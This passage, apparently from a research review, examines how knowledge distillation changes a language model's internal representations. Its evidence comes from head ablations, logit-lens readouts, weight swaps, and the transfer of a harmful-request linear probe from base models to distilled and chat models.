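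The properties become readable in the same order in both models, and the later ones do so at similar relative depths. Dividing each layer's index by the last layer's index gives 0.64 and 0.82 for layers 7 and 9 of GPT-2, and 0.60 and 0.80 for layers 3 and 4 of DistilGPT-2. The curves only partly support the roles assigned to the heads, because a probe could already predict the next numeral with 75% accuracy at layer 8 of GPT-2, one layer before the head that supposedly computes it.

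DistilGPT-2 depends more than its teacher, GPT-2, on the heads it kept. Ablating the next-numeral head lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 78% in DistilGPT-2 and 35% in GPT-2. The contrast is smaller in absolute terms, a drop of 2.9 compared with 2.1, because the logit difference before ablation was only 3.75 in DistilGPT-2 and 6.11 in GPT-2.

The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and a student with half as many layers that Nvidia made by pruning Llama and then distilling it. Ablating one component lowered performance by an average of 0.84% in the teacher and 2.20% in the student. Part of this difference is expected, because each component has to do about twice as much in a model with half as many.

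### Late readouts and early weights

Comparing layers is easier when the student has the same number of layers as its teacher. In *LoOPSD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is the student's starting model with a block of layers run twice. The student runs each layer once and learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on ProofWriter, a test of logical reasoning, from 63.3% to 68.0% after one round of training and to 76.4% by the last round.

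Fan and colleagues then applied the logit lens to identical texts, using the original model's output matrix throughout. The original model and the student had similar readouts in the early layers, and the student's gains appeared in the later ones. These gains were larger after the third round than after the first. The loss was computed only on the outputs, so the researchers did not choose where the gains would appear. But the logit lens often can't read the early layers, so it could have missed changes there, and trained probes would be a better test.

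Weight changes in early layers can also make an answer easier to read in late ones. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) swapped weights between Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek's distilled version of it, and measured accuracy on school maths problems. They swapped only the output projection, the matrix through which attention writes to the residual stream.

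Putting the original matrix back into one layer of the distilled model lowered accuracy by up to 0.06 in the early and middle layers and hardly changed it in the later ones. When the matrices were replaced cumulatively, accuracy fell by up to 0.4 within the first few layers and then gradually approached the original Llama's.

Song and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers are crucial for transferring what a model gains from distillation. The swaps support this only in part, because each one creates a hybrid model that was never trained as a whole. The distilled model's layer 10 was trained with the distilled layers below it, so it may work less well when those layers are replaced, even if they don't hold the skill being tested. Replacing the layers from the top down would test whether the early layers matter most regardless of order or only because they were replaced first.

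Fang and colleagues provide some evidence that training on outputs can bring a student's activations closer to a teacher's. They first trained a student to match activations in the last three layers of three specialist teachers, one each for maths, code and logic. Over ten updates per subject, they phased this out in favour of matching output probabilities. By then the mismatch in activations had fallen to between 30% and 39% of its first recorded value. It fell further, to between 13% and 19%, while the student trained only on outputs. However, the earlier training on activations may have made this further fall possible, and the texts used to measure the mismatch changed as the student did.

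### Applying a base model's probe to its successors

The studies so far measure similarity across all activations or follow particular heads. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) instead follows one property, whether a request is harmful. For each of four base models, the study also covers DeepSeek's distilled version, which was trained on R1's outputs, and the original developer's chat model.

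The prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that use similar alarming words, such as requests about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens and trained a logistic regression probe on those from the base model. Each test used a type of prompt that the probe had not trained on. Tsatsos then applied the same weights, offset and standardization to the successors.

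The *safety direction* is the difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts. The table gives its rotation from the base model to each successor and the change in the transferred probe's AUC.

| Base model | AUC on the base model | Distilled: change in AUC | Distilled: rotation | Chat: change in AUC | Chat: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
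| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The changes in AUC are small and have no clear relation to the angles, but some loss is still possible. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval extends down to −0.045, and the true uncertainty is larger because the training folds overlap. On a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

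The result does not depend on one particular layer. Tsatsos chose the layer separately in each fold, using only the training prompts, and the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 in Llama and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B. Fixing one layer per model gave changes between −0.019 and +0.027. The rotation appeared at every layer of every model. With the difference of means as the probe, the largest loss at any layer was 0.030, at layer 24 of the distilled Llama.

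### Why a rotation of 30 degrees costs so little

Two directions 30 degrees apart are closely related, since random directions in such large spaces are nearly at right angles.

Let $u$ be the base model's safety direction and $u'$ the successor's, both of length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Suppose the successor's safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and means $d\sigma$ apart along $u'$. A probe along $u$ finds a gap between the means of

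$$d\sigma\,(u \cdot u') = d\sigma\cos\theta.$$

The old probe's scores still have a spread of $\sigma$, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The separation therefore falls from $d$ to $d\cos\theta$. Since $\cos 30° = 0.87$, the old probe would keep 87% of the separation if only the rotation mattered. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a $d$ of 1.81. Multiplying this $d$ by $\cos 30°$ gives 1.57, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.87, so the full predicted loss is about 0.03.

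The old probe's AUC need not fall if the classes move further apart. For example, the gap between the class means could be $(2, 0)$ in a base model and $(2, 1.15)$ in its successor, both with a standard deviation of 1. The direction has rotated by 30 degrees, but the gap along the old probe's direction, the first coordinate, is still 2 and its AUC is still 0.92. A new probe would capture the full gap of 2.31, of which the old probe captures 87%, and reach an AUC of 0.95. The real data look similar, in that a new probe trained on the distilled model exceeded the base model's original AUC in all four families, by 0.003 to 0.026.

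The transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the new probes' separation in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is at right angles to the probe's weights and so doesn't affect the probe's output. In the example above, the whole change is at right angles to the old probe, yet the old probe keeps only 87% of the new probe's separation. For it to keep more, the new part of the gap must also be of little use to the new probe, perhaps because prompts in the same class vary widely along it. The pattern is tentative because it rests on four averages with wide intervals (p = 0.035) and the chat models did not show it consistently.

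The angles also depend on how the coordinates are scaled. Without rescaling, a few very large coordinates dominated the cosine between the safety directions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled version, and this cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across folds. Tsatsos therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before computing the angles.

### Whether the change concerns safety

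Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of these labels covered every way to divide the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. The other three were whether a prompt begins with "How", whether it contains a capitalized word after the first word, and whether it is longer than the median prompt.

Distillation rotated these directions about as much as it rotated the safety direction. The safety direction rotated slightly more than the directions for all 35 group divisions in three families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth, by about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation therefore seems to have changed the activations broadly, with no special effect on safety.

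On XSTest, a text-only classifier reached an AUC of 0.728, and the base models' probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On OR-Bench, where the task was to separate toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful, the classifier reached 0.640 and the probes scored 0.03 to 0.20 higher. Part of what transferred may therefore be a direction for alarming language.

The probes' decision threshold transferred less well than their ranking. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The AUC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Reusing a probe as a filter would require resetting the threshold for each successor model.

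### What a changed layer says about imitation

A distilled model's layer can change without becoming more like the teacher's. Tsatsos did not record R1's activations, so the rotations measure how far a model moved from its base model, but not whether it moved closer to R1. The chat models' safety directions also rotated, by up to 34 degrees, although their training did not use R1's outputs. The transferred probes likewise show that the students kept a distinction already present in their base models, which is not evidence that they acquired one from R1.

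Evidence of imitation has to include the starting point. For a similarity score $S$, such as CKA, the gain at layer $l$ is

$$G_l = S_l(\text{student}, \text{teacher}) - S_l(\text{starting model}, \text{teacher}).$$

If layer 0 of DistilGPT-2 began as an exact copy, its gain is slightly negative. A positive gain would show that the student moved towards its teacher, but training on similar text might also cause this. Measuring that effect requires a control student with the same starting weights and a similar amount of training on text from another source. Studies of subliminal learning often include such controls, but neither DistilGPT-2 study does.

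Even when the gain at layer $l$ exceeds the control's, the weights responsible may be in an earlier layer. A student could learn to match its teacher's outputs by adjusting only its last few layers, so an unchanged layer doesn't rule out imitation. Models with similar activations can also behave differently, as DistilGPT-2's failure on the names task shows.
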